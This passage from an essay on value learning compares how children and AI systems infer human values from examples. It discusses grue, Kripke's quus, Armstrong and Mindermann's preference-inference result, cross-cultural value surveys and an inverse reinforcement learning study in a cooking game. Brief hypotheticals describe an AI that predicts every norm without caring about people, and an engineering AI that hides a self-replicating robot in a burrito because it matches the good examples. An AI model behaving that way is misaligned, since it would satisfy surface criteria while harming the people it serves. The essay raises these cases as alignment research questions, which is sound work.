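Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the cultural account to AI in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They think people mostly decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like theirs. The brain fills in the answer from past experience, roughly as a language model continues a text. A community's approval and disapproval determine what counts as appropriate, which changes over time and between settings. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service system.

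On this theory, an AI system has to learn what is appropriate in each setting and keep up as standards change, but it does not have to find one set of values behind everything people do. That would make divergence harder to define, since the same answer could match human standards in one place and violate them in another. The theory suits language models because they learn from a huge record of people commenting on one another's conduct. If Heyes is right, children also learn to think about norms from such commentary. But a system could predict every local norm without caring about any of them, and appropriateness, like the size principle, gives a learner little reason to reject an unjust norm.

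### Correction and the spread of human values

If people correct one another throughout life, the differences between them are those that correction has not removed. Outside the laboratory, correction is mostly mild. Heyes points out that Westerners seldom accept a loss to punish a stranger's offence against somebody else when nobody is watching, and that people in small-scale societies rarely do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Much everyday enforcement instead takes easier forms, such as gossip, teasing, coldness and advice, with courts and police as a backup.

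Even mild correction can have a large effect if it continues for years. Suppose that random influences shift each person's view on some question by about 1 unit a year, and that other people's reactions then remove 20% of the distance between that person and the group average. The typical distance from the average settles at about 1.7 units (1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67). Without correction, it would reach 5 units after 25 years (√25 = 5), three times as far, and keep growing.

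Grace's second step therefore requires an AI system to learn in a similar way to people and to receive about as much correction. Developers correct AI systems by training them on human judgments and sometimes by retraining them after release. A system that stops learning at release will not drift from year to year as a person might. But its mistakes will remain until somebody notices them and changes the system, whereas a person may notice a friend's disapproval within seconds.

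Enforcement can also make people's values look more alike than they are. The children in the slideshow experiment gave less in an unfriendly neighbourhood without changing their minds about littering, and adults may also follow a norm they privately reject. Between societies, conformity and enforcement can have the opposite effect and push two groups apart, even when every child in both learns the local norms accurately.

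## Why examples alone do not determine a value

When adults correct a child, they give one more example, and the child still has to work out what it is an example of. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century that no finite set of examples settles this. Yet children tend to learn roughly what their teachers meant, so something besides the examples must guide them.

### Kindness until 2030

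Suppose a girl has watched her father be kind to everyone he meets. She concludes that he values kindness and expects him to be kind to people he meets in the future.

A puzzle about emeralds shows how much she is assuming. Every emerald examined so far is green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the first generalisation implies that an emerald first examined after t will be blue, while the second implies that it will be green.

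We can do the same with the father by calling people "krind" if they are kind to everyone they first meet before 2030 and indifferent to everyone they first meet from then on. Everything the father has done so far fits both kindness and krindness. The size principle does not favor either value, because each prescribes one way of treating every person, so neither covers fewer cases. Krindness is absurd, but people have often held values with similar limits, such as kindness only within their own village. A girl who has never left the village could not tell that value from kindness to everyone.

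Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. A child learns such words from the people around it, and so also picks up their habits of generalising.

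But a child needs some sense of what resembles what before it can learn any words. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, links the puzzle to an innate ability to sort things into kinds, and suggests that natural selection favoured ways of sorting that led to good predictions. Because selection rewarded survival and not goodness, this sense of similarity may be less trustworthy for morality than for emeralds. It is still useful for learning what another person values. The girl only needs to sort situations as her father does, whether or not his sorting is correct by some independent standard, and he probably has much the same sense of similarity.

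Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about rules. He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2, correctly writes every even number up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a sceptical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. Kripke asks what fact about you proves the sceptic wrong.

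In the moral case, the sceptic suggests that when the father told his daughter to be kind, he meant krind. Goodman's puzzle was about what the girl can conclude from her father's behaviour, but Kripke's is about whether there is anything definite for her to get right. The father could reply that he had a rule in mind, "be gentle with everyone", but the sceptic would ask what he meant by "everyone". The father could also object that krindness is more complicated than kindness, but simplicity only helps to choose between possible facts about what he meant, and the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact.

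The father might also point to his dispositions, since he would be kind to people he met in 2031. This answer is more promising, but it leaves no room for mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If what people mean is whatever they are disposed to say, 28 is the right answer for that person. Similarly, if the father always loses patience with his brother, his impatience would be part of his value, though we would normally call it a failure to live up to that value.

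Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for such a fact and appeals to the community instead. On this view, we say that people mean addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, which is useful when we want to buy five apples from them. Critics reply that this solution assumes the kind of fact it was supposed to do without, because there must be some fact about whether we are following our own rule for saying that someone means addition. The dispute is still open. In practice, the usual test of whether a child or an AI system has learned a value correctly is whether others agree with its judgments about new cases.

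### Learning to see what matters

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as builders learn to build by building. A child does generous things because adults insist, and gradually comes to enjoy them and choose them for their own sake. He thought people are born able to acquire virtues but do not yet have them, and that practising badly makes people worse. Habituation assumes that the learner already feels pleasure, pain and shame in roughly the ways the teacher does, so that the teacher can attach those feelings to the right acts. It also assumes that the learner takes the lesson to be about generosity rather than about pleasing whoever is present.

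*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) draws on Aristotle and Wittgenstein to argue that someone who has learned kindness notices when a situation calls for it, and that noticing this is reason enough to act. No list of rules could replace this ability, because any list will eventually give an answer that strikes its own author as wrong. For example, "avoid upsetting people" fails when respecting one person's right will upset another. A truly kind person has to recognise that the right matters more here, so kindness cannot be learned separately from fairness.

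A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why, and the pupil then handles new cases without further advice. McDowell thinks this is possible because, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, a few examples can change which similarities a person notices. The pupil has to share a great deal with the teacher, including interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous. McDowell accepts that nothing deeper than this shared background guarantees that people will go on in the same way. He thinks the pupil's success would be harder to explain if it depended on guessing a universal formula behind the examples, since nobody can state the formula and countless others would fit.

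McDowell also holds that nobody can see a situation exactly as a kind person does and still act unkindly. Someone who fails to act kindly has only a clouded view of the situation, perhaps because of a competing desire. On this account, the young children in Boston who knew they should share their stickers, but kept most of them, had not fully learned what sharing requires. Opponents say that two people could see the same facts and differ only in what they want. Their view is attractive because we can imagine an AI system that predicts every kind act without caring about anyone. McDowell would have to say that such a system did not fully understand kindness, even if its predictions never failed.

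*Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (Zagzebski, 2013) starts from admired people instead of situations. People could talk about gold long before anyone knew about atoms, because "gold" meant whatever is the same element as that stuff over there. Zagzebski proposes that good persons are likewise "persons like that", whom we pick out by admiration. We can do this without knowing what makes them good, and can find out by studying them. Stories about admired people help train admiration in each new generation.

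The learner must therefore admire the right people. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, objects that people have also admired Hitler, with catastrophic results. Zagzebski relies on admiration that survives reflection, which would exclude some tyrants, but people can reflect with bad values too. The comparison with gold is also weakest here. If a few of the nuggets people point to are fool's gold, chemists can find out, because most of the samples share an atomic structure that does not depend on anyone's feelings. It is far from certain that the people a community admires share anything similar. Even with an exemplar, the learner must still decide which similarities count as being "like that". A young footballer who copies a star's religion along with the training routine has generalised from the wrong feature.

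### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, called the person's policy π, which is far more than any child knows. The observer has to divide π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including all biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

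Suppose that a woman misses a party to comfort a friend. At least three pairs fit:

- She is rational. Comforting the friend has a reward of 1 and the party 0, and she picks the higher.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Comforting the friend has a reward of −1 and the party 0, and she picks the lower.
- She has no preferences. Both rewards are 0, and she simply acts this way.

An observer can extend each of the three explanations to everything she does by assigning a reward of 1, −1 or 0 to whatever action she takes. Waiting until 2030 would show whether the father is kind or krind, but waiting would never show which of these three explanations is right. Asking her would not help, because her answer is another action that fits all three.

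How an AI system should help her depends on which explanation is right. On the first, it should drive her to her friend's house. On the second, it should keep her away, and on the third there is nothing to help with. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. The system can't protect itself by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

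When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But once the policy is given, writing down any of the three explanations above takes only a few more instructions, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

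None of them is right, since even the rational version treats every slip as something the woman wanted. A realistic explanation would say that she cares about her friends but sometimes forgets to call them. It would also have to specify every bias and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer than an unrealistic one. If it is 20 bits longer, a learner who halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit will consider the unrealistic one about a million (2²⁰) times more probable. More observations would not change these odds, because both explanations fit all of them.

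They do not prove that the realistic explanation is longer, and offer this only as a conjecture. Their result about reversed values does not depend on it. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and because reversing both signs takes only a short instruction,

|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c,

where c is a small constant. Simplicity therefore cannot tell what people want from the exact opposite. One could invent a programming language in which the right explanation happens to be the shortest, much as one could choose a language in which "green" is basic and "grue" is not. But to choose that language, one would already have to know the answer.

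The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoids the problem by giving the learner the assumption that people tend to choose options with a higher U. If β were −5 instead of 5 and every U had the opposite sign, exp(βU) and every choice probability would be the same. Most inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. This assumption rules out reversed values, but it makes a system misread consistent mistakes, such as the choices of someone with an addiction.

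### Why people manage, and whether AI systems can

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. There need not be many of these assumptions. A child who takes smiles and relief as signs that people got what they wanted, and tears as a sign that they did not, can already reject the idea that the woman hoped to make her friend miserable. Inborn social drives might supply these first assumptions, and the child could use them to learn much of the rest, including which mistakes people commonly make.

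An AI system might get these assumptions from text. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of remarks such as "she meant to call but forgot", which separate what people wanted from what they did. A language model has to learn to interpret people this way to predict such writing. The mathematical result still applies, since writing is also behaviour, and someone must decide to treat the remarks as mostly true. But that is a modest assumption, which people make about each other all the time. Reversed values are therefore a much less serious concern with language models than with a system that only observes people's movements.

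Text is less reliable where people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people answer questions about their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Text also contains few examples of things nobody has been able to do. A reader of the essay *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagined showing an AI with superb engineering skills millions of good and bad burritos, then asking it for one. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would look more like the good ones, because none of the bad ones contained a robot. The author replied that the system would do better if it also saw what happens to people who eat the burritos.

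De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, develops a similar idea. You can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, though you have never seen this person near a scorpion. You infer it from other things the stranger almost certainly values, such as staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected in this way, so a learner can infer some of them from others. The value of an outcome o is

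V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose that Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and not having it 0, and believes that a vaccine would lower her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is (−10 × 0.08) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.2. If she dislikes the injection itself by 0.5, the vaccine is worth 0.7 to her, and she will probably get it. A learner who sees her get it can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

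This is a strong reply to the burrito problem. A system that knows people value their health, and knows what the robot would do to them, doesn't need examples of burritos with robots inside. The reply also helps with the father's case. If he is kind because he minds other people's suffering, he will have the same reason to be kind to people he meets in 2031, since they can suffer too.

The method still needs a starting point, because the father might care only about the suffering of people he met before 2030. Reversing the sign of every basic value in the formula also reverses every V, so the connections between values stay intact. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people act sensibly on what they want and believe, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot establish this. Given that assumption, a few well-understood basic values can determine many others. It remains unclear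 what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop.

### Agreement between similar learners

People who learn from the same examples can agree on a value even when the examples do not determine it. Suppose 20 different values fit a set of examples equally well. Two learners who picked among them at random would agree only 5% of the time. If children who see these examples choose the same value 95% of the time, most of their agreement must come from other things they share, such as a sense of similarity, feelings and assumptions about other people.

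Children may end up with values close to those of the people who raised them more because they learn in similar ways than because the examples contain enough information to determine those values. An AI system trained on human writing may share some of the assumptions people bring to learning, but researchers would have to test this with cases unlike any in its training, where different values that fit all the examples lead to different choices.

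## How much human values vary

Grace's second step uses the differences between people as a guide to AI divergence, so the size of those differences matters. People in most countries rank broad values in nearly the same order, but two countries can disagree so strongly about abortion and homosexuality that their answers hardly overlap.

This is partly because researchers measure different things. Some ask people how important broad goals are to them and compare the rankings. Others collect moral judgments about particular acts, or ask whether behaviour such as singing on a bus is appropriate. Others study choices that require giving something up, such as whether to share a reward with a stranger or end a marriage. These measures can give different results, as the Boston sticker experiment showed.

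### A shared ranking

The most widely used list of values comes from Schwartz, who reasoned that all people have to meet biological needs, coordinate with others and help their group survive, and derived ten broad values from these requirements. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares how people around the world rank these values. Respondents rated specific values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (supremely important), and the researchers averaged these ratings to score each broad value. The table shows the results for adults in 13 countries.

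| Value | Goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 |
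| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | 2.85 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Most countries' ratings of the ten values closely followed the average of the other countries. The correlation averaged 0.92 and was 0.80 in Chile, the least typical of the 13 countries. Schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54 ranked the values similarly, again with benevolence first and power last.

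The African samples fitted less well, with average correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. In a few of these samples, the answers did not clearly separate all ten values, which suggests that some respondents found the abstract questions hard to use. But confusion cannot fully explain the poorer fit, because the African samples correlated with one another above 0.9.

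These figures compare averages, which can agree even when individuals do not. Suppose each person's rating of each value differs from the one in the table by about one point, in a direction unrelated to anyone else's. The ratings of two people chosen at random would correlate at a little under 0.4, but the average ratings of two groups of 200 people would correlate at about 0.99, because the individual differences would cancel out.

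Groups can also differ in meaningful ways even when their ratings correlate highly. American students' ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, but the Americans ranked hedonism third, while students worldwide ranked it seventh. Teachers in Singapore matched the worldwide pattern for teachers just as closely, but ranked security first and self-direction only fifth.

### Acts that societies praise

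People could share a ranking of abstract goals and still disagree about which acts are good. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether some acts are considered good everywhere in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They think morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

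"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, for passages that presented any of seven behaviours as morally good or bad: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. In 961 of 962 cases, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft as a sign that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other passages about Chuuk approved of respecting property.

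This is good evidence against the idea that any behaviour might count as good somewhere. It is weaker evidence that all seven are good everywhere, because the researchers found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of them per society. They also defined the behaviours broadly. Taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocity, so a society that praised revenge and one that praised forgiveness would appear to agree. Respect for property requires only that people do not steal from their own group. The results are therefore compatible with Prinz's observation that many societies have approved of killing outsiders.

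The seven behaviours can also conflict, for example when someone has to choose between their family and their wider group. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages describing such conflicts in which neither side was simply the good one. Two societies could approve of all seven behaviours and still make opposite choices whenever those behaviours conflict.

### Where people disagree

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, made people choose between values they might all approve of. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. For example, they might have to choose between three elderly pedestrians and a family in the car. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people on each side, their age and sex, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries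 and territories.

The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the choice was between younger and older people, visitors saved the younger side about three times in four. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion only slightly changed the strength of these preferences, and none reversed a preference.

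Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was strongest in a Southern cluster of mostly Latin American countries, where visitors also had a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters.

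The clusters may overstate the disagreement. Before forming them, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries, so a country could stand out on a preference that hardly varied. The visitors had also chosen to take part, and probably used the internet more and knew more about driverless cars than other people in their countries. Still, the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from Americans' choices, which would be unlikely if most answers were careless clicks.

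Some disagreements between countries have grown over time. The World Values Survey covered 76 countries more than once between 1981 and 2022. Their national averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The spread more than doubled for the question of whether homosexuality can be justified. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality for children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The gap has grown mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region have become more alike.

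Any measurement of how much human values vary applies only to the time when it was made. For example, a survey in 1981 would have found less variation between countries in attitudes to homosexuality than one in 2022.

### Everyday norms

Most of what children learn about conduct concerns less dramatic matters. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of ten situations. People everywhere ranked the 150 combinations in much the same order. They also agreed on what was wrong with particular behaviours. For example, they generally thought that kissing in a job interview was vulgar and that laughing aloud in a library was inconsiderate.

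The remaining differences were fairly small but followed a pattern. Societies that put more weight on individual freedom and avoiding harm than on loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. They cared more about how behaviour affects other people and less about whether it is indecent.

A comparison with an earlier survey found similar shifts across societies over 20 years. People in all 22 societies compared had become more accepting of crying, and in nearly all of them more accepting of listening to music on headphones. In most, they had become less accepting of flirting and arguing. But participants in the new survey had an average age of 27, and more than half were students, so the results may not hold for older people. Eriksson and colleagues also caution that the questions they used to measure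 moral priorities did not work in exactly the same way everywhere.

Agreement between societies about everyday norms comes partly from extreme cases. Almost everyone agrees that talking in a park is more acceptable than shouting at a funeral, and including many such comparisons raises the correlation between societies. An AI system could get all of these right and still be wrong about the cases on which people disagree.

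### How much two groups overlap

The gap between two averages means little without knowing how widely people within each group are spread. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation. Suppose that two groups have the same standard deviation, that their values follow the familiar bell curve, and that their averages are g standard deviations apart. The curves cross halfway between the averages, and the overlap consists of the two tails beyond that point:

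overlap = 2 × Φ(−g/2),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its average if x is negative, counted from the other side: in other words, the area to the left of x. If the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart, each tail starts 0.15 standard deviations from its group's average and contains about 44% of the group. The overlap is therefore about 88%.

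With a gap of this size, a person's group is a weak predictor of their values. A random member of the higher group would score above a random member of the lower group only 58% of the time. Two people from the same group would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and two people from different groups by 1.15.

The gap matters more at the extremes. About 1 in 740 people in the lower group would score more than three standard deviations above the lower group's average, compared with about 1 in 290 people in the higher group. Surveys often miss such people. If 1 person in 1,000 holds some unusual value, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including anyone who does. We can therefore learn much more from national averages about the middle of the range of human values than about its extremes.

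Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated overlaps for 22 measures of values and attitudes, using World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. On average, the answers from two countries overlapped by 84%, and their means were 0.39 standard deviations apart. Answers from groups that differed in age, sex, income or education overlapped by 96% or 97%. The lowest overlap between two countries was 6%, on sexual and other personal matters such as abortion and homosexuality. People in Pakistan found these hardest to justify, and people in the Netherlands and Sweden found them easiest to justify. If the bell-curve formula holds, an overlap of 6% means that the two countries' means are nearly four standard deviations apart.

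Societies can also differ considerably in how often people give something up for others. In the experiment by House and colleagues, 54% of adults in Phoenix gave one of two rewards to an anonymous person, compared with 20% of Hadza adults. In both groups, at least 20% shared and at least 46% kept both rewards, so the groups' choices overlap by 66%. These two societies were among the most different of the eight studied, so this overlap is not comparable with the 84% average for attitudes.

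### Within countries and between them

The same figures give a rough idea of how much variation lies between countries. The total variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between country averages + average variance within countries.

If the variance within countries is 1 and the country averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, two countries chosen at random will differ by about 1.13τ on average. An average gap of 0.39 then makes τ about 0.35 and the variance between countries about 0.12. Differences between countries therefore account for 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, of the total variance, and the other 89% lies between people in the same country. This calculation treats the 22 measures as though they all varied equally, but the share between countries would be far larger for attitudes to homosexuality.

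Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three large sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Conformity was the only value whose pattern fit the idea that a culture consists of values its members share, which would mean that people within a country agree with one another and differ from people elsewhere.

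The cultural theories of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich do not require every value to follow that pattern. Conformist copying could make a group nearly uniform in a practice such as sharing food, while its members still differed in how much they valued excitement. But the large variation within countries is a reason not to treat a country as having one set of values that an AI system could learn. A system that learned the average values of Brazilians would still differ from most Brazilians on some values.

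### Separating differences from noise

Some of the variation within countries is noise in survey answers rather than disagreement. People misread questions, hesitate between two answers or respond differently when they are tired. Researchers can estimate this noise by asking the same people the same questions again a few weeks later.

Suppose the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7. If nobody's values changed in between, 30% of the variance is noise, and one person's two answers will typically be 55% as far apart as the answers of two different people (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). Removing the noise would shrink the typical distance between people to 84% of its measured size (√0.7 ≈ 0.84).

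Noise has the opposite effect on comparisons between countries. It mostly averages out in a country's mean but makes individuals look more spread out, so countries seem to overlap more than they do. If 30% of the variance within each group is noise, a measured gap of 0.3 standard deviations is really about 0.36, and the overlap is 86% instead of 88%. The share of variance that lies between countries would rise from 11% to about 15%. This correction could matter for the figures from Hanel and colleagues, because the survey measured each of Schwartz's ten values with a single question.

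Retests also help compare children with the people who raised them, as Grace's second step requires. In Jennings and Niemi's survey, parents' and children's views on prayer in schools correlated at about 0.3. At that level, a parent and child are typically 84% as far apart as two unrelated people. If 30% of the variance is noise, the true correlation is about 0.43, and the figure falls only to 76%.

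In a retest, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which hides noise, or they may have changed their minds, which looks like noise. A single round of questions leaves even more uncertainty. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* reports how people in several European countries judged the severity of different diseases. When they placed 15 disease stages on a scale, differences between the diseases accounted for 66.5% of the variance, and differences between countries for less than 3%. The roughly 26% left over could be real disagreement about particular diseases or inconsistency in how people used the scale, and only repeated answers could show which.

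The results also depended on the form of the question. When people had to choose between helping patients with one disease and helping patients with another, the diseases accounted for only 36.7% of the variance, and differences between countries for about 11%. People may agree that one disease is worse than another but disagree about how many patients with the milder disease they would leave untreated to help someone with the worse one. They may also find such questions harder.

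### Habits of answering

Two people with the same priorities may rate their values differently because one gives high numbers more readily, a habit psychologists call a response style. For example, one might rate benevolence 7 and power 5, while the other rates them 5 and 3. Repeating the questions would not reveal or correct this error because people tend to answer in the same style each time.

Schwartz and Bardi corrected for national response styles by shifting the ratings so that every sample had an overall average of about 4. This removes differences caused by response style, but it would also hide a real difference if people in some country cared more about all ten values. The corrected figures therefore measure people's priorities among the values, not how strongly they hold them overall.

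People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman in a very religious village might call herself untraditional even though she would seem traditional in Stockholm. This could make countries look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz checked for this effect and for response styles, and concluded that neither explained the agreement they found.

The choice of questions also affects the ranking somewhat. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the specific values into two sets 20 times and compared the importance of the ten broad values as measured by each set. The two measurements correlated at 0.82 on average, so another questionnaire would probably produce a similar ranking, with some values moving a place or two.

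Studies in Finland and Israel tested whether respondents claim to hold values that sound good, and found that people who tried to make a good impression did not consistently rate the most popular values higher. Ratings also predict behaviour, including serious decisions such as divorce. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) found that people who valued self-direction, stimulation and hedonism were more likely to divorce, and those who valued tradition and conformity were less likely to. Personal values made more difference in countries whose culture emphasised autonomy. This suggests that people in other countries may differ more in their values than their behaviour shows, because they have less freedom to act on those values.

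### Power and reflection

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary people in ordinary situations. Most people who rate power as unimportant, for example, have never had much of it. Even the Moral Machine, which posed life-and-death choices, had at most five characters on each side, and participants knew that nobody would really die.

Small differences in people's values may not show in their behavior until the stakes are high. Suppose one person cares a tenth as much about each stranger's welfare as about their own, and another doesn't care about strangers at all. Neither will pay £10 so that a stranger gets £20, because even the first person values the stranger's gain at only £2, so the two would look the same in a sharing experiment. But if each could pay £10 to give £1 to every person in a city of a million, the first would value the result at £100,000 and pay, while the second would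 still refuse. A survey limited to small gifts would miss this difference, even though the first person would help the city as its ruler and the second would ignore it.

Surveys also record what people think now, which may differ from what they would think after years of study and argument. Two people may both oppose assisted dying, one because doctors make mistakes and the other because life is sacred. Learning about better safeguards might change only the first person's mind, and the two would then disagree. Evidence could also resolve some disagreements, such as when two people who both want to protect children support different laws only because they disagree about which law would work. Researchers cannot know whether such reflection would widen or narrow the range of human values without asking people again afterward.

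## What AI systems learn from examples of human values

In the second step, Grace predicts that an AI system will differ from its teachers about as much as people differ from one another. Researchers can test part of this prediction by training systems on examples of human conduct and checking how the systems act in new situations.

### Altruism in a cooking game

In one experiment, AI agents learned how generous people are by watching them play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soup and earned 10 points for every soup delivered. A second cook, which was secretly a computer program, worked in a kitchen where the onions were much further from the stove. It called for help whenever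 it walked past the counter between the two kitchens with empty hands. Players could leave an onion there for it, but this left them less time to cook. In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14.

The researchers cut the recordings of this round into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or on the shared counter. Inverse reinforcement learning then looked for a reward function that would make a simulated cook behave as each group did:

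1. The program describes every moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook has an onion. A neural network turns these numbers into a reward, which is arbitrary at first.
2. A simulated cook learns by trial and error how to collect as much of this reward as possible.
3. The program compares how often the simulated cook and the human players reached each situation.
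4. It raises the reward for situations that the players reached more often, lowers it for those they reached less often, and goes back to step 2.

If μ(s) is how often a cook reaches situation s, the change in the reward for s follows the difference μ_players(s) − μ_simulated(s). Suppose an onion ends up on the shared counter in 20% of the players' sequences but only 5% of the simulated cook's. The difference is positive, so the reward for an onion on the counter rises and the simulated cook shares more in the next round. The reward stops changing when the simulated cook behaves like the players.

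The agent trained on Latino players valued the other cook having an onion at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the agent trained on White players, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways, without training the agents further. The agent trained on Latino players still had the stronger preference for sharing in all six, where copying the players' exact movements would have been of little use.

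The last test replaced onions with money. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent, and both had unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players again donated more. However, the researchers did the hardest part of the generalising themselves, by deciding that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource" and carrying over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. A child who has learned to share sweets has to notice without such help that money is similar. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino players would have donated more than White players, or how closely the agents' behaviour matched either group's.

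The experiment shows that the method can detect which of two groups shares more and apply the difference elsewhere. It does not give a figure for Grace's d, because the researchers measured the players' generosity by counting onions and the agents' by comparing average rewards. It also covers only one value in one game, where players lost nothing but points by helping. Each agent learned a group average, which describes few of the group's members well. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino players and 0.21 among White players, at least twice the gap of 0.10 between the averages.

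### Errors that more examples correct

Rajesh Rao, the senior author, said in the University of Washington's announcement that the results should scale with more data and more varied data. Grace also expects divergence to shrink as data grows. The cooking game shows when this is true.

Part of the error is random, because another 110 Latino players would have had a slightly different average. The typical size of this error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of players. This is 0.28/√110 ≈ 0.027 for the Latino average and 0.21/√190 ≈ 0.015 for the White average, so the gap of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.06. Four times as many players would halve the margin.

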